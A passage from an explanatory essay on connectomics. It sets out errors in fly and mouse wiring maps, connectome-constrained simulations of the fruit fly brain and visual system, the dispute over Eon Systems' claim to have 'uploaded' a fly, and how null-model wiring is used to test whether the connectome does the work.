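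The reasoning behind the filter holds only if the mistakes are independent. A merge can give a neuron a whole branch's worth of false synapses, which is why so many false connections in the raw mouse map looked strong. The filter is therefore safe only after someone has removed the merges. It also discards real connections. More than half of the receiving sites in the fly map are unattached, so a true connection of eight synapses might appear as three or four and be discarded.

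A modeller also needs the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. This depends mainly on the transmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases. Experts can often judge the sign from the synapse's appearance in mammals but not in insects, and molecular tests can take weeks for each type of cell. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to recognise six transmitters from small cubes of image around each synapse. The network classified 87% of individual synapses correctly, and 94% of neurons when each neuron was assigned the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses.

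Voting can't correct a mistake that most of a neuron's synapses share. Kenyon cells, the main cells of the fly's memory centre, release acetylcholine, but the network labelled them as dopamine cells. It also identified only 33% of the cell types known to release serotonin. Eckstein and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of serotonin examples in the training data.

The last step, inferring sign from transmitter, relies on a rule of thumb. FlyWire treats acetylcholine as excitatory and both GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. But *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* points out that the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors.

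What a circuit does depends on which of its connections excite and which inhibit. One circuit in the fly begins in the ocelli, three small light sensors on top of the head. Dorkenwald and colleagues found that neurons further along this pathway receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the other side. They inferred that the circuit should roll the fly towards the light; swapping excitation and inhibition would make the same wiring roll it away.

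### The maps so far

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its first connectome took about a decade of manual work. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that by 2021 researchers had completed eight more in two years. Maps of larger brains are less complete.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | What to bear in mind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | about 10,000 | includes electrical synapses | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
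| Fly larva, brain | about 3,000 | about 500,000 | a young animal, with far fewer neurons than the adult | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fly, brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | 44.7% of receiving sites attached | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fly, brain and nerve cord | about 156,000 | roughly 100 million in the animal | 18% of detected synapses have identified cells on both sides | Bates and colleagues |
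| Mouse, cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 84,000 | 524 million | 1,433 proofread axons | Bae and colleagues |
| Human, piece of temporal cortex | about 15,000 | about 130 million | less complete tracing than in the mouse | Celii and colleagues |

Neuron counts for the adult fly's brain differ mostly because FlyWire released its map in stages. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used version 630, which had 127,978 neurons. In that version the central brain was finished, but the optic lobes, the large visual regions on either side, were about 80% complete, and most of the missing cells were photoreceptors. Version 783 has 139,255 neurons, usually rounded to 140,000. One well-known simulation of the fly's brain has 127,400 neurons, close to the count in version 630, so most of the 12,000 or so it lacks are probably photoreceptors.

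The map that Bates and colleagues published in June 2026 joins the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier maps of the two came from separate animals, so researchers could follow only a minority of the roughly 3,100 neurons that run through the neck. The new map took 155 proofreaders about 38.6 person-years, not much more than FlyWire needed for the brain alone, but only 23% of its receiving sites are attached to identified cells.

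People describe this map as "embodied", though the images cover only the brain and cord. The team worked out which muscles, organs and sense organs the neurons serve by identifying the types of neuron that connect those body parts to the nervous system. They estimated how strongly each neuron influences others by simulating the spread of signals with a simple linear model. In the model, sensors in a body part had the strongest influence on the neurons that drive that part, while the brain regions for learning and navigation had only a weak influence on them.

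Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter it was "kind of a mystery" how those regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*). Many weak connections may add up. Anatomical strength may also be a poor guide to real influence. According to the article, researchers have already found mismatches between anatomical and functional maps in flies and worms.

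Researchers disagree somewhat about which animals have a complete connectome. Bates and colleagues list only worms, sea squirts and comb jellies. Dorkenwald and colleagues say that the fly's brain arguably qualifies. Carboncopies (2025), a foundation that promotes whole-brain emulation, counts both the fly and the zebrafish, and argues that the bottleneck has moved from collecting data to building and validating models. That is fair for the worm and perhaps for the fly, but not for mammals, whose circuits for drives and reward, which lie mostly outside the cortex, are still unmapped at this level of detail.

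### The cost of a whole mouse brain

The US National Institutes of Health has begun a programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, that aims to map the wiring of a whole mouse brain. The programme also covers long-distance connections in the human brain, according to the Allen Institute's *Unlocking the Mind's Virtual Twin*. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect the mouse images to take up an exabyte, 500 times the data from the cubic millimetre.

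In the MICrONS project, five microscopes took six months to image a cubic millimetre. At that rate, the same five would need roughly 250 years to image 500 times as much tissue. Finishing in ten years would take about 125 such microscopes, which is expensive but conceivable.

Proofreading is the main obstacle to mapping a mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons. At FlyWire's average pace of about 4,200 neurons per person-year, proofreading them would take some 17,000 person-years, or a little under $1 billion if a year's work costs $50,000. But mouse axons take far more work than fly neurons. If each needed 500 edits, a proofreader would spend about a week on it, and the total would be about 1.5 million person-years and $75 billion. Even this is probably too low for the many axons that run well beyond a cubic millimetre.

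These are rough estimates that assume no further automation. NEURD already makes some corrections without human help and has more than tripled how fast people separate merged neurons. However, it only removes false merges, and proofreaders spend the most time extending broken axons. Jain and Lichtman say that many labs are still working out how to map the whole mouse brain, so the date of a finished map depends on how soon software can extend axons reliably. A cubic millimetre is about a millionth of a human brain, so images of the whole brain at the same resolution would fill roughly 2 zettabytes (2,000 exabytes).

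Newer imaging methods might change these figures. In expansion microscopy, researchers physically enlarge the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its details. LICONN, one such method, shows synaptic connections and selected molecules in the same sample. Labels for these molecules could distinguish cell types, which might also help software avoid merging separate cells. Jain and Lichtman describe a proposal to use X-rays to make stained tissue give off electrons, which could produce images quickly.

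### What the wiring leaves out

The exclusive-or networks from the previous section show why a correct wiring map may not be enough. In the subtracting network, the OR unit and the AND unit receive connections from the same two inputs. Only the strength of those connections differs, 1 for OR and 0.4 for AND, so the two units would look the same on a map that showed only which units connect. Raising the OR unit's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 would also turn it into an AND unit without changing any connections.

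In a real neuron, the nearest thing to that threshold is excitability, or how readily the neuron fires. It depends on the ion channels in the neuron's membrane, which can't be identified from the usual electron microscope images. The images don't show the strength of a single synapse either. Modellers commonly assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues cite evidence that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Some large fly neurons also have compartments that work partly independently, so treating each neuron as one unit can be a mistake. Each of these gaps adds free parameters to the model.

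Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between neurons, appear in the worm's connectome but not in FlyWire's, because FlyWire's images were not sharp enough to show them. Glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system, are visible in those images, but proofreaders have corrected only a few of them. Sharper images and more proofreading should narrow these gaps.

Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, are harder to deal with because they can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring. The same wiring may do different things when the animal is hungry and when it is frightened. The fly also has about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones, and *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* says there is no robust method for detecting how neuropeptides modulate a circuit.

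For AI, the most serious omission from a connectome may be the rules of learning. A connectome is a snapshot, so it may contain the result of learning without showing how experience changed the synapses. It is also unclear whether anyone can decode that result. Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation support a $100,000 prize for decoding a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. Nobody had won it by December 2025.

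Each large map also comes from a single animal. FlyWire's map largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, where the two overlap, on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections. This suggests that much of the wiring is the same from fly to fly. But wiring in the memory centre varies a good deal, and male and female brains are known to differ. A modeller with only one map can't tell which details matter and which are peculiar to that fly.

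An artificial network has none of these gaps, since researchers can read every weight and every unit's activity exactly. In the mouse, researchers matched only 15,439 mapped neurons to their recorded activity by hand. Automatic matching extended this to about 37,000, but agreed with the hand matches only 83% of the time. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can also change one weight and run the same input again. This wasn't possible with the MICrONS mouse because it was dead before its wiring was mapped.

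## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

To turn a connectome into a simulation, a modeller has to add an equation for how each neuron's state changes over time and find every value in it that the microscope images don't show. In 2024 two groups did this for the fruit fly. One gave every neuron in the brain the same equation and adjusted a single number by hand. The other modelled only part of the visual system and set 734 numbers by training the model to detect motion.

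### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the simulation of 127,400 fly neurons mentioned in the previous section. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a cell that sends pulses. Incoming pulses push the cell's voltage up or down. When nothing arrives, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the cell fires a pulse of its own and starts again from rest. The equations for each neuron are

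dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

where v is the voltage, v₀ is its resting value and g is the push from recent input, also in millivolts. When another neuron fires, g jumps by n × W, where n is the number of synapses between the two cells and W is the effect of one synapse. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron excites and downwards if it inhibits. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so a neuron has to climb 7 millivolts to fire. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5, which means that the push fades faster than the voltage can follow it.

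Shiu and colleagues set W, the free parameter, to 0.275 millivolts. Solving the equations with these values shows that one pulse through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a single pulse would need about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. An input neuron that fires 100 times a second would need only about 50, because the effects of its pulses overlap. Most connections have far fewer synapses than that, so a typical neuron in the model fires only when several of its inputs are active together.

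Shiu and colleagues used the fly's feeding response to choose W. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. They picked the value of W at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built in and shouldn't count as a success. But they did not tune the model to match the neurons between the sugar sensors and MN9, or anything outside feeding.

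The phrase "one free parameter" slightly understates how much the model assumes. The voltages and time constants come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons, but nobody measured them in these 127,400 cells, and the model gives every cell the same values. It also treats inhibitory and excitatory synapses as equally strong. Shiu and colleagues checked some of these choices against experimental results, which the standard model predicted with 91% accuracy. Lowering or raising W by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy to 85% or 88%. Changing the relative strength of inhibition by half reduced it to 88% or 89%. These results are reassuring, but the tests don't cover the tenfold difference in strength reported for some fly synapses.

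Every neuron in the model is silent until the experimenter makes some of them fire. This makes experiments easy to interpret, because any activity must come from the stimulus. When the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons become active, and at 200 times a second, 455 do. Shiu and colleagues stimulated each neuron that responded to sugar and found 47 that could drive MN9 by themselves. They also silenced the neurons one at a time to see whether MN9 depended on them, and silencing any one of 14 of the 47 cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

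### What the 95% means

To test such predictions, the team bred flies in which red light activates a chosen type of neuron. They did this for 106 cell types from the brain's main feeding region and watched whether the flies lifted the segment that MN9 controls. In the model, they made the same cell types fire 50 times a second and counted any firing in MN9 as a predicted movement.

| | Flies moved the proboscis | Flies did not | Total |
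|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, which is the much-quoted accuracy of 95%. But only 14 of the types move the proboscis, so predicting "no" for every type would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Of the 11 types it predicted would move the proboscis, 10 did, whereas 11 types chosen at random would have included only one or two. The model also missed 4 of the 14 true activators, so its positive predictions are reliable, but a negative prediction is weaker evidence. The accuracy also depends somewhat on the simulated firing rate, since stimulating the cells 200 times a second added five false positives.

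Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Excluding the 106 cell types, where most of the answers were an easy "no", 84% agreed. The model was weaker at finding essential neurons. Earlier experiments had identified five cell types that flies need to respond to sugar, but silencing them in the model had a large enough effect for only three.

The most convincing results are ones nobody would have guessed from the map or from earlier work. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. Activating them in flies suppressed the response to a weak sugar solution, but the flies still extended the proboscis towards a strong one. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both, as the model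 had predicted.

A test on grooming is even better evidence, because W was not tuned on that circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a cell that helps trigger grooming. One group makes 103 synapses onto it and the other makes 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies matched the prediction. A person reading the map would probably have expected both groups to activate it. In the simulation, three apparently inhibitory neurons suppressed the second group's effect, and silencing them allowed that group to excite aBN1. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

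To check whether the connection strengths mattered, the modellers shuffled them at random, keeping only their overall distribution. Stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in 100% of simulations with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. This rules out the possibility that any network of the same size, with equally strong connections, would activate MN9. However, the test is lenient. The shuffle changes almost every property of the wiring at once, including how much total input each neuron receives, so it can't show which property was responsible. The modellers had also chosen W because it made the real wiring drive MN9. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, argues that comparisons of this kind favour the real wiring because the scrambled versions use parameter values chosen for the original.

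### What the silent brain gets wrong

The model's mistakes are informative because several have an identifiable cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom appears to inhibit a neuron called Scapula, which appears to inhibit Roundup, one of the main neurons leading to MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that in a living fly Scapula fires steadily and inhibits Roundup, so activating Phantom silences Scapula and lets Roundup fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

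The simulation will miss any circuit that works this way unless another input has already made the inhibitory neuron fire. Giving every neuron some background activity would be a poor fix because each cell type has its own background rate. These rates would add thousands of free parameters, and nobody has measured most of them.

The model fails for a different reason on Usnea, another cell type in the feeding circuit. Activating or silencing Usnea strongly affects feeding in flies, but the model predicted that neither would. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides, in Usnea cells only, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Even if the map of Usnea's connections is accurate, it doesn't show how the cell affects feeding.

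The model's results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory, which affects about a quarter of the fly's neurons. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead, this affected the results more than any change in synapse strength they tried. The bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and in the test on 106 cell types, the share of inactive types that the model wrongly predicted to be active rose from 1% to 16%.

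*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls a simulation like this "a twin of the wiring" and says that such simple neurons limit it to predictions about populations rather than single cells. That seems too strict, because the model correctly predicted which inputs would activate aBN1, and there is only one aBN1 on each side of the brain. But Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's absolute firing rates, and they expect it to handle precise timing poorly. They rely on differences between conditions, such as whether adding a bitter taste lowers the activity of MN9. That is enough to list the cells involved in a reflex, but an engineer who wanted the simulated circuit to control something would also need its output to be the right size and arrive at the right time.

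### Letting a task set the numbers

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which different types of neuron can have different properties. The model covers 64 cell types in the parts of the visual system that detect motion. The researchers built its 45,669 neurons by combining reconstructions of 1,801 neurons from two pieces of tissue into an average local pattern, then repeating that pattern across 721 columns, one for each point that the simulated eye samples. This is a sensible approximation because the fly's visual system is highly regular, but it removes any differences between columns.

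Many neurons early in the visual system don't fire pulses. They release more or less transmitter as their voltage changes, so the equation for each neuron has no threshold for firing:

τ · dV/dt = −V + V₀ + e + Σ α · σ · N · f(Vⱼ)

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, and e is the light signal, which reaches only the photoreceptors. The sum runs over the neurons j that connect to this neuron. N is the number of synapses in each connection, σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and f leaves positive voltages unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. N comes from the connectome. The signs σ come mainly from data on which genes each cell type uses to make transmitters and receptors, but for a few types they are guesses.

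Three kinds of parameter remain unknown. All neurons of a type share a resting voltage V₀ and a time constant τ, which sets how quickly they respond. One large neuron counts as two types because its parts work separately, so there are 65 values of each. The third kind is α, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same for every connection between a given pair of types. There are 604 such pairs, so the model has 65 + 65 + 604 = 734 free parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues also calculated how many it would have had under weaker assumptions.

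| Assumptions, each added to those above | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | about 2.2 billion |
| The same pattern repeats in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the map exist | 55,185 |
| Within each of these, strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

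The largest reduction comes from assuming that the pattern repeats, which engineers also assume in ordinary image-recognition networks without any data from flies. The last two steps rely on the details of the connectome and together divide the number by about 500.

To set the 734 parameters, the team trained the model to estimate optic flow, which is the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. They used 23 sequences from the computer-animated film *Sintel*, for which the true movement is available. They turned each frame into a coarse grey mosaic and fed it to the simulated photoreceptors. A small separate network, called the decoder, read the current activity of 34 cell types and produced the estimate. Because the decoder had no access to earlier moments, any comparison between past and present had to happen inside the fly model. Training adjusted the 734 parameters and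 the decoder's weights together, in small steps, to reduce the error. The researchers never gave the model recordings from fly neurons.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, which ended up with different parameter values, and focused on the ten with the smallest errors. They showed these versions the same kinds of flashes and moving edges that physiologists had shown to flies in 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to brightening and others to darkening, and experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best version was right for 30. The versions also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as detectors of moving bright and dark edges, and predicted no preferred direction for the cells that provide their input. However, the model's Tm4 cells responded to a brief flash in the opposite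 way to real ones.

### What the wiring and the training each contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time to see what each contributed. In one set of models they kept the full wiring, gave the neurons and synapses random parameters, and trained only the decoder. These models still predicted well which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but did poorly on direction of motion. Training those parameters therefore contributed little to the score of 32 out of 32. The score seems to depend mainly on knowing whether each connection excites or inhibits, which the team had learned largely from gene data.

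In other sets of models, the researchers withheld part of the wiring and let training determine the rest. Models given only the connections between cell types predicted activity poorly. Models also given the connections between individual cells could predict that T4 and T5 cells respond more to movement in one direction than in others, but they needed synapse counts to predict which direction. Merging all the excitatory cells into one type and all the inhibitory cells into another made the predictions about as bad as random parameters did. Anatomists therefore have to sort the neurons into types before this method can work, which is a considerable job.

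So both the wiring and the task are necessary for predicting motion detection, at least in this model. The need for a task limits the method to circuits whose function modellers understand well enough to write down the correct answers before training. Biologists had studied fly motion vision for decades, but for most of the brain nobody could write such a task. Shiu and colleagues raise this objection and add that the approach needs many more free parameters. Their own model needs no task, but it has only one adjustable number, so it can't represent a cell type that is unusually excitable.

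### Different mechanisms from the same wiring

The 50 trained versions had the same wiring and task but did not all work the same way. In a real fly, T4c, one of four kinds of T4 cell, responds to bright edges moving upwards. Some versions reproduced this preference, and their average error on the task was 5.297. In another group, T4c preferred downward movement, and the average error was 5.316, less than half a per cent higher. Even in a group where T4c had no preferred direction, the average error was only 5.357.

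The task did not force T4c to stand for "up", because the decoder was trained at the same time and could use the cell as a signal for either direction. In the versions with the wrong direction, two inhibitory inputs to T4c, called Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Across all the versions, those with smaller task errors tended to have more realistic direction preferences, with a correlation of 0.60. Task error therefore helps identify the right version, but the version with the smallest error could easily have a wrong mechanism.

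Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published the classic demonstration of this degeneracy, described in the first section, in 2004. They modelled a small circuit that produces a steady rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. They tried a great many combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties, and found that very different ones produced practically the same rhythm. A modeller who finds one combination that works therefore has no reason to assume that the animal uses the same one.

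A chain of three neurons, A, B and C, shows why. Suppose that B is a times as active as A, and C is b times as active as B, so that C = a·b·A. If a is 1 and b is 6, C is six times as active as A, and the same is true if a is 6 and b is 1. Someone who records only A and C can't tell these cases apart, but recording B would distinguish them. Averaging across animals can also produce a model that matches none of them. If one animal has the first pair of values and another has the second, the averages are 3.5 and 3.5, which makes C about 12 times as active as A instead of six. This is a problem for models that borrow typical values from the literature, as most have to.

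Degeneracy also affects task training without a connectome. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*, cite evidence that networks trained on the same task from different random starting points reach qualitatively different solutions, only some of which resemble recordings from animals. They suggest that a network's earlier training helps determine which solution it reaches. They trained a 100-unit network controlling a simulated six-muscle arm to reach from any point to any other, as a monkey can before it enters a laboratory, and then trained it on specific laboratory tasks. On two tasks, its activity resembled that of a monkey's motor cortex more closely than did the activity of networks trained directly on the task. On a third, in which two targets appeared at once, the directly trained network was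 the better match. A richer training history can therefore help, but it doesn't reliably lead a network to the brain's solution.

### How much a few recordings can settle

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method had worked partly because each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, which leaves fewer strengths to guess. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they knew the right answer. For each network, they built a second one with the same connections and signs, trained it on the same digits, and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, each off by up to 50%, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the connections were. Synapse counts can therefore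 be very useful without measuring strength exactly, but they need to be about as accurate as those estimates. The test networks had no loops, unlike most brain circuits.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how many neurons in a network with loops someone would have to record to predict the activity of the rest. They used a simulated "teacher" network in place of the brain. A "student" network had the teacher's exact connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. The researchers adjusted the student's neuron properties until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the others. Two of the teachers used connectomes from real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks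 which way an adult fly is facing.

Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. Fitting the same recordings without the connectome did not work. The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent ways it varies, and not on the size of the network. For example, the fly's circuit for facing direction has low-dimensional activity. Its neurons form a ring with one patch of activity that moves round as the fly turns, so the patch's position nearly determines what each neuron is doing. This result implies that a ring with ten times as many neurons would need about the same number of recordings, as long as it still had a single moving patch.

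This helps anyone hoping to copy circuits from larger brains, where recording every neuron is not feasible. Engineers can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to choose which neurons to record first. Models of the fly's visual system are consistent with the theory, since the trained versions in which T4c has its true preferred direction also give Mi4 and Mi9 the right preferences. But the simulated student had two advantages that a neuroscientist lacks: an error-free connectome and neurons that obeyed the same equations as the teacher's. If a cell works through neuropeptides, as Usnea seems to, adjusting its excitability in the model will not make up for leaving them out. It is also hard to know in advance how many dimensions a circuit's activity has, because an animal in a laboratory may use only some of them.

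### Models built since

Usable connectomes of mammalian brains are still small, so modellers have to rely more on recordings. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes network models of the mouse cortex that were fitted to recordings and constrained by known biology, such as the division into excitatory and inhibitory cells. The models were better than standard recurrent networks at predicting what would happen when experimenters disturbed the cortex with light, which is a harder test than reproducing normal activity.

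Liu's survey of the field describes several newer models and checks for the fly. Duan, Dong and Fiete derived the moving patch of activity in the facing-direction circuit from its connectivity. Other researchers have connected a model of the brain and nerve cord to a simulated body, which the next section covers. FlyHack found that conclusions about how the Lappalainen model works depend on which trained version someone examines and how they interfere with it. Yad and Nabila compared separate reconstructions of the facing-direction circuit and found that they could differ as much as individual flies do. Some of these differences were enough to break a trained model, so errors in the map can matter even in one of the fly's best-studied circuits.

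Liu also built a model of learning in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. It takes its connections from FlyWire and includes 5,177 Kenyon cells, along with the neurons that bring in smells, the neurons that signal reward and punishment, and the output neurons. The connectome contains no learning rule, so Liu added one that weakens a synapse from a Kenyon cell when dopamine arrives while the cell is active. The model then had to learn, one smell after another, whether each of 60 smells was good or bad. Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unknown quantities, and the model learned well with 95 of them.

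The outcome depended heavily on one of the seven quantities, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. These cells make up about 18% of all Kenyon cells, and the model did best when few of them were active. Published imaging of flies suggests that they account for about 44% of the cells that respond to a smell, and at that value the model failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so Liu concludes that something is wrong with the model rather than with the fly's wiring. Adjusting the numbers until the model learned would have produced a model that appeared to work but had too few active α′β′ cells.

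## Checking that the wiring does the work

A simulation built on a connectome also contains many parts that did not come from the connectome, and sometimes those parts produce most of the behaviour. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fruit fly that follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush dust off itself, walks on and eats. Beside the fly, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain lights up. People soon disputed how much of the fly's behaviour came from the wiring.

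### Eon's fly

On 8 March, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four ingredients: the connections, their strengths based on synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling it "a real uploaded animal".

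The brain model is the one by Shiu and colleagues described in the previous section. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. Andregg's 91% is probably the share of that model's predictions that matched experiments. If so, it applies to a brain model without a body, not to the animal in the video.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual food activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The program calculates how the brain model responds, reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands for the body. Two types of neuron control steering, a third sets forward speed, a fourth triggers grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 controls feeding. By comparison, a real fly has more than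 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain down to the body. The team chose the links between the brain model and the virtual body by hand, including how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how far a steering neuron's firing turns the fly.

Separate controllers, not these commands, specify how each leg moves, and they had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The simulated eyes feed a copy of the Lappalainen model, which passes its activity on to the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company compares its approach to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable engineering, but it means that how well the fly walks is no evidence about the brain model.

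Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with enough built-in skill can make almost any input look like behaviour, even the output of a random generator. It also points out that the glowing brain in the video shows activity from the Lappalainen model, while the Shiu model controls the body. The brain activity viewers saw therefore had little to do with the fly's movements. The foundation calls the walking hard-coded. Eon doesn't describe it quite that way, but in either case the movements didn't come from the connectome.

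The wiring probably contributes something to the behaviour of Eon's fly. Shiu's shuffling test, though lenient, suggests that with scrambled wiring the fly would probably still walk well but rarely eat. Eon Systems warns against taking the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton et al., 2026) connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly. The fly had 148 sensors, most of which measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. The researchers fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, without regard to what each neuron senses in a worm. An artificial network called the decoder turned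 the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

The researchers trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They rewarded it for matching the recorded joint movements of walking flies. They did not train the worm's connections or the random connections from the sensors. The model still learned to walk realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs.

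This works because the worm's neurons receive scrambled information about where the legs are. As long as enough of that information reaches the motor neurons, the decoder can learn to work out the next movement from it. Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's.

They did not test this, as the reviewers pointed out at eLife, which publishes its reviews alongside the papers. The reviewers agreed with the warning against judging such models by their behaviour. One asked the researchers to shuffle the worm's wiring, or replace it with a random network or some other simple dynamical system. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might contain circuits that do help produce a walking rhythm. A third suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a task such as visual navigation. The researchers have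 not revised the version on eLife's site.

The sphinx therefore shows that a model can walk realistically without having the right brain. It doesn't show that the wiring in Eon's fly is useless, partly because the two models are built differently. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but the company's account describes links chosen by hand. If that account is right, Eon had no decoder that could learn to extract walking from any brain. Its fly walked well because its controllers could produce walking before anyone connected a brain to them.

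Shiu conceded part of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the Lappalainen model, said that a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. He added that nobody outside Eon could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network, because Eon had not published the details.

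### Choosing what to scramble

The obvious test is to replace the real wiring with null wiring, but there are many ways to scramble a connectome. The crudest is a random graph, which keeps the number of neurons and connections but assigns the partners at random. The Lappalainen model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, or 33 incoming connections per neuron on average. If that many connections are placed at random, nearly every neuron gets between 15 and 50. The number varies much more in real circuits, and a few heavily connected neurons can change how active the whole network is. A real circuit might therefore outperform a random graph just because of how many connections each neuron has.

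Degree-preserving rewiring removes that explanation. A program picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. Each neuron still has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. After enough swaps, few of the original pairings remain.

| Null wiring | What it keeps | What it means if the real wiring does better |
|---|---|---|
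| Random graph | The number of neurons and connections | Something about the wiring matters, perhaps only the number of connections per neuron |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections | The choice of partners matters, perhaps only at the level of whole regions |
| Rewiring between neighbours | Those numbers and the partners' rough location | The finer pattern of partners matters |
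| Shuffling within a cell type | Which types of cell connect to which | The partners of individual cells matter |
| Targeted shuffle | Everything except one chosen feature | That feature matters |

Scrambling the wiring is only half of the job, because the null wiring also needs a fair start and suitable parameter values.

### An advantage that came from the starting point

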